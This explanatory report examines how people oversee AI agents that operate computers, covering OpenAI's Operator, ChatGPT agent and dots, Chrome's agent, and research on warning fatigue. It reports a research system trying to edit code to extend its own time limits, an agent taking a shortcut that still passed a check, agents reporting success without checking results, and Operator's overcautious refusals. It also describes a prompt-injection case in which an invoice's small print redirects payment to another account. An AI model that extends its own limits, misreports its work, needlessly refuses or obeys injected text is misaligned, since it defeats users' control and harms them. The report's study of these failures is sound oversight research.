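# Human oversight of AI agents that operate computers on a user's behalf

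## What a computer-use agent does and what its user is asked to oversee

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A user can ask one to renew a parking permit, then leave while it works through the city's website in the user's own account, with nobody approving each click. Oversight means supervising the agent so that a person notices its failures and can act on them. The companies that make these agents mostly assign that work to the user. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told customers they were "always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. But users often have no good way to tell when to interrupt an agent, and Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute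 Data & Society, think the promise of control means little unless much else is in place.

In late 2026, computer-use agents are easy to get but not yet common. OpenAI released its always-on agents, called dots, on September 29 (*Introducing dots*) and extended them to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide on December 2 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The best available figure for use comes from a June survey of 7,675 US adults, which Rijo (2026) examined in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. In that survey, 8% of respondents used agentic AI, and 40% would hand an agent at least one everyday task. Both numbers should be treated with some caution because the public relations firm that published them, Channel V Media, sells help with appearing in AI answers and did not disclose how it had defined an agent to respondents. "Agentic AI" is also a wider category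 than agents that click through screens. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb report almost no use of agents by their customers, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*.

### One invoice, step by step

A user might ask an agent to read an emailed invoice, pay it through a web form, and reply to the sender that the money is on its way. The program that runs the agent takes a screenshot and sends it to a language model with the user's instruction. The model returns an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The program performs the click, takes another screenshot, and sends that to the model. The email is now open, so the model can read the amount and account number from the screenshot, and its next click opens the payment page.

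Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the "agent loop" and defines it as repeating without input from the user, which is the most important detail for oversight. The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Google describes the same loop for its own model.

Two features of the loop make supervision harder, even when the user is paying attention. The first is that the model can return several actions at once. A single reply might contain a click on the amount field, the typed amount, a click on "Pay" and a request for a new screenshot. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. If the developer checked only between replies, the user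 would be asked to confirm the payment after it had been made.

The model also sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without looking at the result. On the invoice errand, it could tell the sender that the bill was paid when the payment page had timed out. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after every step, judge whether the step succeeded, and try again if it did not. This is sensible for most clicks, but retrying a payment after a slow response may pay the bill twice.

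How much any of this matters depends on reversibility, meaning how far, and at what cost, someone can undo an action once it has happened. The steps of the errand differ a good deal:

| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Clicks on the email and takes a screenshot | Mostly. The mailbox hardly changes, but a picture of the invoice has gone to the model |
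| Open the payment page | Clicks on a bookmark | Yes, by closing the page |
| Fill in the form | Types the payee, account number and amount | Yes, until the agent submits the form |
| Pay | Clicks once | Sometimes. It depends on the payment method, the bank and the recipient |
| Reply to the sender | Types a message and clicks "Send" | No. A second email can only correct the first |

The two dangerous clicks come near the end of the errand, so an obvious policy is to let the agent run and stop it there. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends roughly this, with a checkpoint whenever the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also lists five kinds of action that each need an explicit oversight rule, though not necessarily the same one: financial transfers, messages to outsiders, deletion, the handling of credentials and changes to permissions.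 The errand includes the first two.

However, the model can make a mistake before it reaches the irreversible step. If it misreads one digit of the account number in the first step, nothing bad happens until the fourth, and by then the wrong digit is in a neatly completed form.

### Why the screen makes this hard

Anthropic's toolset gives the model 17 commands, among them "left click", "type" and "scroll". The command for a left click is the same whether the click dismisses a cookie banner, opens a menu or pays a bill, and it contains little more than a pair of coordinates. Software that connected to the bank through a purpose-built interface would send a request with a name like "make payment", and a simple rule could hold every such request for approval. To apply the same rule to an agent's clicks, a person or program would first have to work out what is under the pointer.

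The user also has many steps to oversee. Even a short errand takes dozens of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a long one can take hundreds. Passi and Singh describe a trial of Magentic-One, a system of five specialized agents that work together. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and a user checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

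The third difficulty is that the agent may act as the user. Anthropic's developer page calls for a sandboxed environment, an isolated computer with little on it worth stealing. Consumer products instead give the agent access to the user's accounts, because an assistant without it would be of little use. Anthropic's version for Mac users lets Claude open apps and work on the user's own machine as the user would. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. To a bank, the agent's click on "Pay" may look exactly like the account holder's.

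Prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in a web page, email or document to redirect an agent, is more dangerous when the agent is using someone's logins. The invoice could include small print telling any AI system that handles it to use a different account number. A language model receives the user's request and the text on the screen through the same channel, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's request. The company has trained the model to resist, and separate classifiers scan screenshots for suspicious text and prompt the model to check where an instruction came from. Anthropic still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and warns that applications with a login raise the risk of a bad outcome. A user watching the agent handle the invoice would have to compare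 account numbers to catch the substitution, because nothing else on the screen would look wrong.

### How people supervise agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) held hour-long interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. They studied how the developers oversee these agents, whereas much of the writing on oversight describes what users should do. They found four forms of oversight, which occur at different stages of a task.

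Some oversight happens before the agent gets a task. Developers set limits beforehand. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another put most effort into a standing file of instructions. Effort varied widely, and one participant used the default mode and had hardly touched the settings. The second form of oversight is joint planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan, debate it, and divide the work into pieces small enough to test one at a time. People put effort into planning because it saved them trouble later. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to go completely hands-off, after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later.

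Participants hardly ever monitored the agent live, which is the kind of oversight that "human in the loop" suggests. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run that was taking too long. Redirecting an agent mid-task also worked badly, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start over. The researchers suspect that participants saw little need to watch because the tasks were small.

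That left reviewing the work afterwards, which participants discussed most. They took shortcuts in doing it. Several read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed a summary of the changes. One developer did read and approve every line, reasoning that colleagues would rely on that knowledge of the code in meetings.

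It is unclear how far these findings apply to an agent with access to a bank account. The participants were heavy users in well-resourced firms, 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. Developers also have automatic tests, tools that compare versions of a file line by line, and usually a way to restore earlier code, none of which is available to someone paying an invoice. If experts with good tools skip live monitoring and skim the results, there is little reason to expect closer oversight from someone whose agent is paying the household bills.

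In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 20 employees of a large technology company shop or book holiday homes with what looked like a web agent. A researcher in another room was moving the mouse, which let the team stage errors and risky moments. Participants liked being able to see the agent's actions, but generally agreed that in real life they would not watch every one, since that would save little time. They wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they could not cancel, and some wanted to be able to send it back to an earlier step without starting over. One participant was content to hear nothing until the final button. Another said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" if nobody was looking at the screen. These are stated preferences from a single session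 on mock tasks, so they do not show how people would respond to approval requests after dozens of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it when the developers they studied lacked expertise. One developer, faced with an unfamiliar software library, described simply having to trust the model. Another shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and found that the lines "looked legit", but they could not have recognized a subtle error. In a preliminary study with 12 users of everyday AI tools, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe times when their checking had lapsed but might not recognize a lapse while it was happening. Repeated success makes the problem worse, and Passi and Singh claim that a highly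 reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than a poor one. Users also pay less attention to the prompts themselves when these are repeated without consequence, a related problem called habituation.

### Four requirements

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behavior, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, and they think it gets most of the industry's effort because it is the easiest to provide. For example, adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

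Their examples show why the other three are separate demands. In a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent was supposed to calculate each fruit fly's average walking speed and then average those speeds across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and only someone who observed the procedure could find the fault. Control can also fail unnoticed if an agent can change its own limits. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, it set time limits on experiments, and the system tried to edit the code to extend them.

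The four requirements are a framework, not an experimental result. Passi and Singh illustrate them with scientists and coding agents but do not measure whether meeting all four reduces harm. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works are not independent. Passi and Singh concede that a user who has to review every action might as well do the job alone. The framework helps identify where a particular safeguard falls short, and this report uses it to judge the cases that follow.

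Suppose the invoice agent stops before the last click and shows the prompt "Pay $480 to Harlow Plumbing?" The user can still refuse. But if the prompt leaves out the account number, the user cannot see that it has changed, and a user who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to check.

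## OpenAI's confirmation rules, from Operator to dots

Confirmation rules set when an agent must ask the user before acting, such as before it pays an invoice. OpenAI has released three computer-operating agents since January 2025: Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots. OpenAI decided when Operator and ChatGPT agent had to ask, and tested how reliably they did so. Users of dots write many of the rules themselves.

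### Refusals, confirmations and watch mode in Operator

Operator, which OpenAI released to a small group of users as a research preview, worked in a web browser on errands such as ordering groceries. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI arrived at its rules. Staff considered users' possible goals and the steps the model might take toward them, and sorted both by how severe and how easily reversible the harm could be. Buying a pair of shoes, for example, involves searching, visiting the checkout page and paying. Finding the wrong shoes does no harm but paying for them does, so the policy put a safeguard on the payment.

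Operator refused to trade stocks, make bank transactions or take high-stakes decisions, even at the user's explicit request, because these tasks were considered too risky. It refused 94% of a set of artificial requests for high-risk tasks. OpenAI had tuned Operator to err on the side of refusing, and as a result it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time in a standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was based on.

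For permitted tasks, the main safeguard was the confirmation point, a preset moment when the agent must pause until the user approves. Operator had to ask before finalizing any action that affected the outside world, such as sending an email, completing a purchase or deleting a calendar event. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete every email that Gmail has filed under a label for GitHub notifications. Operator selects the emails, stops, and asks whether to proceed. The user can still refuse before anything is deleted. However, Operator mentions only the label in its question, so a user who wants to know how many emails would be deleted, or whether they include a personal one, has to check the screen.

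A confirmation point does little to prevent harm that happens before the agent reaches it, such as when the agent types private information into the wrong form. For websites where such mistakes could be serious, such as email services, OpenAI added watch mode, which was meant to pause Operator when the user stopped watching. It did so if the user became inactive or left the page. These are only rough signs of inattention, and a user who kept the page open and moved the mouse while talking on the phone would probably have counted as watching.

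A separate program scanned the screen for suspected prompt injections and paused the agent if it found one. It caught 76 of 77 attempts that OpenAI had collected from testers and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300. OpenAI regarded confirmations and watch mode as extra obstacles for an attacker, since a hijacked agent that still asked before paying would need the user to approve the payment.

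OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use, such as purchases and email management. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight within minutes. The other five were worse: the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, ordered the wrong food, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.

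OpenAI reports that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it does not explain how it calculated this. The figure is close to the result of a test of 607 tasks, in which Operator asked for confirmation of 92% of risky actions. If OpenAI based its estimate on that result, it assumed that every confirmation request prevents a mistake, which seems too generous. An attentive user might spot the wrong name on an email, but would not notice the wrong date on a medication reminder unless they remembered the right one.

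### ChatGPT agent and takeover

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as Operator's successor. It combined Operator's browser with a tool for long research and the ability to run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes much the same layers of protection as Operator's.

OpenAI still wanted the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, but the agent did so less reliably than Operator had. It refused in 89% of test cases, compared with 92% for the version of Operator that ran on GPT-4o and 98% for the version that ran on the newer o3. If the agent failed to refuse a transfer, it would normally still have asked the user to confirm it. This extra safeguard helps, but it leaves the user approving something that OpenAI had decided the agent should not do.

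Watch mode carried over and, once the agent was in a sensitive setting such as a logged-in bank account, stayed on for the rest of the task. Tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, so a user might have to watch the agent sort email for half an hour. At launch OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a malicious web page could not trick it into revealing what it remembered about the user.

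ChatGPT agent handles passwords through takeover, in which the user operates the agent's browser directly in the middle of a task. When a website requires a login, the agent pauses and asks the user to take control. The program captures no screenshots while the user types the password, which helps keep the password out of the model's view. The user then hands the browser back, and the agent tries to continue where it stopped. Users can also take over at any other point, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

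Takeover gives the user more control than any prompt does, but only while it lasts. Login cookies persist between sessions, as in an ordinary browser, so the agent may still be logged in to a website the next day. OpenAI advises users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions and warns them against vague requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

### What confirmation recall measures

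OpenAI measures confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks for it. If a test includes 100 such actions, and the agent asks about 91 and carries out the other nine without asking, its recall is 91%. OpenAI reports recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for Operator on GPT-4o and 92.1% for Operator on o3.

The differences between these scores mean little. If the July test was similar in size to January's 607-task test, chance could move each score by about two points in either direction. ChatGPT agent was more capable than Operator, but there is no sign that it was better at asking for confirmation when it should.

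OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because it found that a large fraction of the cases scored as failures were scoring errors, but it did not publish the fraction. If half of the failures were errors, the true recall would be about 95.5%, and if three quarters were, it would be nearly 98%. OpenAI's note is about ChatGPT agent's score, so it is unclear whether the Operator scores need the same correction.

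ChatGPT agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked for confirmation every time before it completed a financial transaction or edited permissions, for example on a document in cloud storage, and 99.9% of the time before it sent a high-stakes message. The omissions were therefore mostly on less serious actions, where failing to ask usually does less harm. However, OpenAI gave no separate figure for deletion, and a deleted folder can be as hard to recover as a payment.

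In OpenAI's trial of the unprotected Operator model, 5 tasks in 100 went wrong in ways that were severe or hard to reverse. If the agent failed to ask for approval in 9% of those cases, roughly one task in 220 would end in such a mistake without the user being asked. In the other cases, the agent would ask, and the outcome would depend on the user. This estimate assumes that making a mistake and failing to ask are unrelated, which is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands what a button does is unlikely to ask for approval before clicking it.

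Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks needless questions. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be unbearable to use. Precision, the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, would show this problem. OpenAI published a precision of 90% for Operator's injection monitor, but neither system card gives a precision figure for confirmations.

The test also ends once the agent asks its question. An agent that asks "Shall I pay?" with the wrong account number already in the form gets full marks, whether or not the user checks the number before agreeing. The scores come from 2025 models, while dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which may ask at a different rate. Anthropic's test of permission prompts separately addresses whether people read such questions.

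### Permission levels for connected apps

ChatGPT can act for a user through apps as well as by clicking through websites. "Apps" is OpenAI's term for connections to outside services such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack. Reading a message and sending one are both clicks on a website, but they are different requests in a connected app, so each can have its own rule there.

OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels. Users may see only some of them, depending on the app and the account.

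| Setting | Reading information | Making low-risk changes | Making higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead if the action is low-risk | Goes ahead | May ask, or may refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, if the app supports the action |

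The third level depends on what OpenAI counts as low-risk. An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or would be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples are sending messages, creating, editing or deleting files, changing account or security settings, spending money, and sharing personal details such as health information. Operator had to ask before similar actions. But OpenAI says only that these actions *may* need review, so a user who picks this level cannot tell in advance exactly which ones they will be asked about.

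OpenAI says the fourth level carries elevated risk. Users cannot choose it for their whole account, but it may be available for a single app or connected account. For example, a user could let ChatGPT act without confirmation in a spare calendar but require it to ask before every action in a work mailbox.

Users can also change the rules from the card that appears before an action. The card may let them allow the action once, allow it along with future low-risk actions in the same account, or always allow supported actions in that account. This is convenient, but it means users make a lasting decision when they are probably trying to get back to something else. OpenAI doesn't offer the "Always allow" button for actions that require additional safety review or to members of managed workplaces.

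The levels control only when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. According to a related OpenAI help page, they do not change what an app can access, so setting Gmail to "Always ask" leaves the mailbox connected. Ending that access takes a separate step.

Permissions matter more when no conversation is under way. Eligible users can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start the agent by sending an email. If the task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action. The permission the user chose, perhaps months earlier and with a different task in mind, determines whether the action requires approval.

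The set of possible actions can also grow in the meantime. For some apps, OpenAI lets workplace administrators decide whether new actions start out enabled, disabled, or enabled only if they are read-only. Disabling new actions does not affect those already enabled.

### Dots and their rules

Dots keep working between conversations. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own computer in the cloud, which its owner can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. With permission, a dot can also work on the owner's laptop.

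While a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, but its access to the owner's apps is read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. This is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation point because it does not rely on the model recognizing that it should ask.

The results can be useful. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and the tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a dot finds that the price of a television its owner recently bought has dropped by $300, checks the store's policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The dot does nearly all of the work before it asks, so the owner has not followed the steps that led to the request and may not have known about the errand.

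Other rules come from the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users give dots goals, define what dots can do on their own, and set preferences through a feature called Custom Rules. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can pause a dot at any time. Actions that could involve an account or share information must also pass auto-review, which Riley describes as a check before the action. This automated check allows or blocks the action in place of the user. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

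On December 2, OpenAI gave dots the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords, subject to the user's approval. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a small security site, points out that this approval covers more than the login, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Logins also persisted under takeover, but the user had the website open and typed the password. Now the user can approve a login from a phone without ever seeing the site. The new method does have a security benefit when used with the password manager 1Password, since, according to OpenAI, the model never sees the password.

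US subscribers to the Plus plan got Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Ortiz also reports a new activity view, in which users can monitor background work and stop or redirect it. Checking this view is optional, whereas watch mode stopped the agent when the user wasn't watching. That rule would make little sense for an agent marketed as working while its owner is away.

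With dots, OpenAI reversed several precautions it took with ChatGPT agent in 2025. ChatGPT agent launched with memory off, while dots start with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user. For large organizations, agent mode was off by default, but dots are on unless an administrator opts out. OpenAI warns users on ChatGPT agent's help page not to tell it to handle everything, yet its launch announcement for dots described them as agents "built to handle everything."

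It is harder to say how well the approval rules work in practice. Shipper (2026) tested a dot for a few days before the launch and reported "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" in *Vibe Check*. Shipper does not say whether the dot asked too often or lacked permissions it should have had, and one person's experience of unfinished software is weak evidence. Both Shipper and the dot also became confused about whether the dot should be working on its own computer, in the browser of the main conversation, or in a separate thread. This confusion may matter more for oversight, because an owner who does not know where an agent is working will have trouble watching it.

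### Google's fixed list for Chrome

Google chose a more traditional design for the agent in its Chrome browser. According to Google's December 2025 description of the agent's security, the agent has to ask the user before it opens certain sensitive websites, such as those that deal with banking or medical information. It also has to ask before Chrome signs in to a website with a saved password and before consequential actions such as a purchase, a payment or a message.

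Chrome checks a website's address against a list, so the first of these questions does not depend on the model's judgment. Purchases and messages are harder because something has to recognize that the next click will make a purchase or send a message. Google faces the same problem here that OpenAI measured with confirmation recall.

The two companies also treat bank websites differently. Chrome's agent asks the user before opening one, while ChatGPT agent could open one only if the user stayed and watched. A dot needs approval to sign in with a saved password, and what it may do after that depends partly on its owner's rules.

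### What users gain and lose by writing the rules

A fixed list treats everyone alike, so someone who sends 20 routine payment reminders a week has to approve each one, just like someone writing to a divorce lawyer. Cheng and colleagues found that people differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. If users can switch off the questions they find pointless, they may pay more attention to the ones that remain.

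The main drawback of a rule is that the user approves actions nobody has seen yet. A confirmation prompt for the plumber's invoice can show the amount, the recipient and the account number. If the user had instead told the agent to pay any bill from Harlow Plumbing under $500, an invoice with a swapped account number would satisfy the rule, and the agent would send the money to the thief without asking. The user could write a rule that also specifies the account number, but only if they had thought of that attack beforehand. Passi and Singh list this kind of knowledge among their requirements for oversight, and users need more of it to set rules than to answer prompts.

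Many people will not write rules. One professional developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had mostly kept the defaults, and ordinary users have less reason to explore the settings. For these people, OpenAI still decides when the agent asks for confirmation, through its defaults and its definition of a low-risk action. They may be less aware of this than Operator's users were, because ChatGPT approves low-risk actions silently and sometimes denies a request without showing a prompt.

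User-set rules also make an agent harder to test. OpenAI could calculate recall for Operator because it had a single policy on which actions needed confirmation. When every user has a different policy, the same email may need approval in one account and not in another. A company could still write a few hundred plausible sets of rules and measure how often the agent obeys them. That would catch an agent that ignores its instructions, but an agent that follows an unwise rule would still score well.

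## What browser security warnings showed about repeated prompts

OpenAI's tests of confirmation recall end when the agent asks its question, so they don't measure whether users read it. Browser makers faced the same problem years earlier. When a browser detects a possible attack, it can cover the page with a warning, but it usually lets the user continue because the alarm may be false. Many security experts believed that users ignored these warnings. Their evidence came mostly from small laboratory studies, and in one, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

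*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser security warnings on their own computers. The study covered 25,405,944 warnings over about two months in 2013, using data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share. For each type of warning, Akhawe and Felt calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to reach the page.

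| Warning | What triggers it | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | The site is on a Google list of sites that spread malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | The site is on a Google list of sites that trick people, for example into giving up passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | The browser cannot confirm the site's identity, which it needs to do for a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

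Users heeded most of the warnings in every category except Chrome's certificate warnings, which made up about two thirds of all the warnings in the study.

The types of warning differ in how often they are right. Google's lists contain very few mistakes, so someone who clicks through a malware warning is almost always taking a real risk. A certificate check fails when an attacker intercepts the connection, but also when the site's owner has set up the server badly or let the certificate expire, and the browser usually cannot tell these cases apart. Real attacks are rare, and Akhawe, Amann and colleagues warn in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe* that false alarms use up the attention people need for real ones. In both browsers, users ignored certificate warnings, the type most often wrong, at a higher rate than the others.

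### Why the same warning worked better in Firefox

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users, and false alarms alone do not explain the difference. The number of clicks required may not explain the rest. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took one click more than Firefox's, and Chrome users still clicked through those more often. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. If so, following an agent's prompt with "Are you sure?" would probably have little effect.

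Part of the gap comes from what each browser counted. Chrome did not let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, much as Operator refused bank transactions, so its rate excluded those warnings. Firefox let users decide in nearly all cases, and users may have been especially careful on such sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

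Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but continues to another site on each of nine visits. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and record 90%, even though the person behaved the same way. The extra warnings might also lead the Chrome user to pay less attention to them.

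A warning's appearance also affected how often users clicked through it. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. To isolate the effect of this design, Felt's team showed it to Chrome users. In slides on the experiment, Felt gives click-through rates of 68% for Chrome's own warning, 56% for the Firefox design in Chrome, and 33% for Firefox itself. The slide has "47%?" next to the 56%, so the design explained about a third of the gap between the browsers if 56% is correct, or three fifths if 47% is.

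The placement of details also mattered. Chrome named the specific problem in the main text of its warning, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the details for a later dialog, and the type of problem made little difference to what people did there. Few users looked for more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If an agent puts the account number behind a "Details" link, few people are likely to see it.

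Among Chrome users who saw a certificate warning, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common error fastest. Akhawe and Felt plausibly interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue, but some of these users may have been returning to a site whose certificate had always been faulty and harmless.

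### How quickly attention falls

Habituation may explain the fatigue. Most of this research uses a theory in which the brain forms a model of something it has seen and responds less when the same thing appears again. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used brain scans and mouse tracking and found that people got used to a warning more slowly if its appearance kept changing. The study covered only one session, so it could not show whether attention returns after a break or whether the novelty of changing warnings wears off.

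In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed 15 people for a working week. Each participant spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 20 warnings four times a day in the same form, and another 20 in four versions: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling animation, and with a zoom.

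Brain activity and eye movements both fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling over the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, by about 0.4 points on average, which was too little to offset the decline. By the fifth day, the brain scans showed no significant recovery. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss of attention but did not improve the overnight recovery. Because the response fell automatically, the researchers doubt that training people to try harder would be enough.

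The participants looked at 160 pictures of warnings a day, with nothing at stake. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports the same scanner experiment and a more realistic one. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, about a third of which included a forbidden request.

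At first, students rejected 87% of the apps that made forbidden requests. By the end of the three weeks, when each student had seen about 70 warnings, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55% of such apps, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

The quiz makes it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the rules. But none of the apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but point out that it applied equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain the 21-point difference between them. Habituation is the most likely reason for the difference, although a warning that moves or changes color might also make a request seem more dangerous. Even with the changing design, students installed about a quarter of the apps they had been told to reject.

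### Android's permission screens

In 2012, Android users saw a list of permissions on the last page before they installed an app, and had to accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four of them (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the list but did not look, and the other ten (42%) had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so these users may have grown tired of seeing it.

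Reading the list did not guarantee understanding it. In an online survey of Android users, only 3% answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. This was a strict test because respondents had to select every right option and no wrong ones, but the mistakes were still serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35% knew that it let the app place calls. In the interviews, three of the four people who had chosen an app that could send text messages without their knowledge said it could not do so.

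Felt and colleagues recommend naming risks rather than technical resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They also suggest hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, because people who see pointless warnings learn to treat all warnings as unimportant. Asking for a permission when an app needs it would give users more context, but it would also interrupt them, and earlier studies had found that people click through security dialogs.

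### Three reasons for clicking through

A user who clicks through a warning may not have looked at it, may have looked without understanding it, or may have understood it and reasonably decided it was a false alarm. Click-through rates don't distinguish between these cases, which need different remedies.

If people are not looking at warnings, the designer can show fewer of them or vary their appearance. The Android users who thought that permission to place calls covered their credit card needed plainer wording, with the important fact on the first screen. Fewer or more varied warnings would not have helped them.

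When people ignore warnings for good reason, the designer has to make the warnings more accurate. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that rejecting security advice is often economically rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do. In the abstract, which Schneier (2009) reprinted in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, Herley writes that "100% of certificate error warnings appear to be false positives". If that is even nearly true, a person who clicks through every certificate warning will almost never regret it. A more frightening design might make such people obey, but it would mostly keep them away from safe websites. This reasoning does not justify ignoring malware warnings, which are nearly always right.

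*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they had just responded to a real warning as they did. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. This is good evidence that inattention is not the only explanation, but the survey probably undercounts inattentive users because people who hardly looked at a warning may not realize it.

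### How far the comparison applies to agents

Users should find an agent's prompts easier to understand than browser security warnings. "Pay $480 to Harlow Plumbing?" describes a concrete consequence in ordinary words, and it concerns a bill that the user asked the agent to pay. Few browser users know what a certificate issuer is, let alone whether to trust one. However, users can understand a question and still lack the facts to answer it, for example when an account number has changed and the prompt doesn't show it.

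Frequent prompts could be a much bigger problem with agents than with browsers. Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings in about 4.5 million browsers over 34 days, or roughly one every nine days for each browser that showed any. Someone who gives an agent three errands a day, with two confirmation points in each, would see six prompts a day. Students in the app store experiment saw fewer than that, yet within three weeks those whose warnings always looked the same were ignoring almost half of the relevant ones. People may start ignoring prompts sooner when they arrive close together, and Anthropic has measured a fall in catch rate within a single session with an AI agent.

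A browser shows a warning only when a check has failed, but an agent that must confirm every purchase also prompts the user about correct ones. This makes its prompts more like Android's permission screens, which users usually approved. Users may therefore learn to approve the agent's prompts without reading them, even if it follows its rules perfectly.

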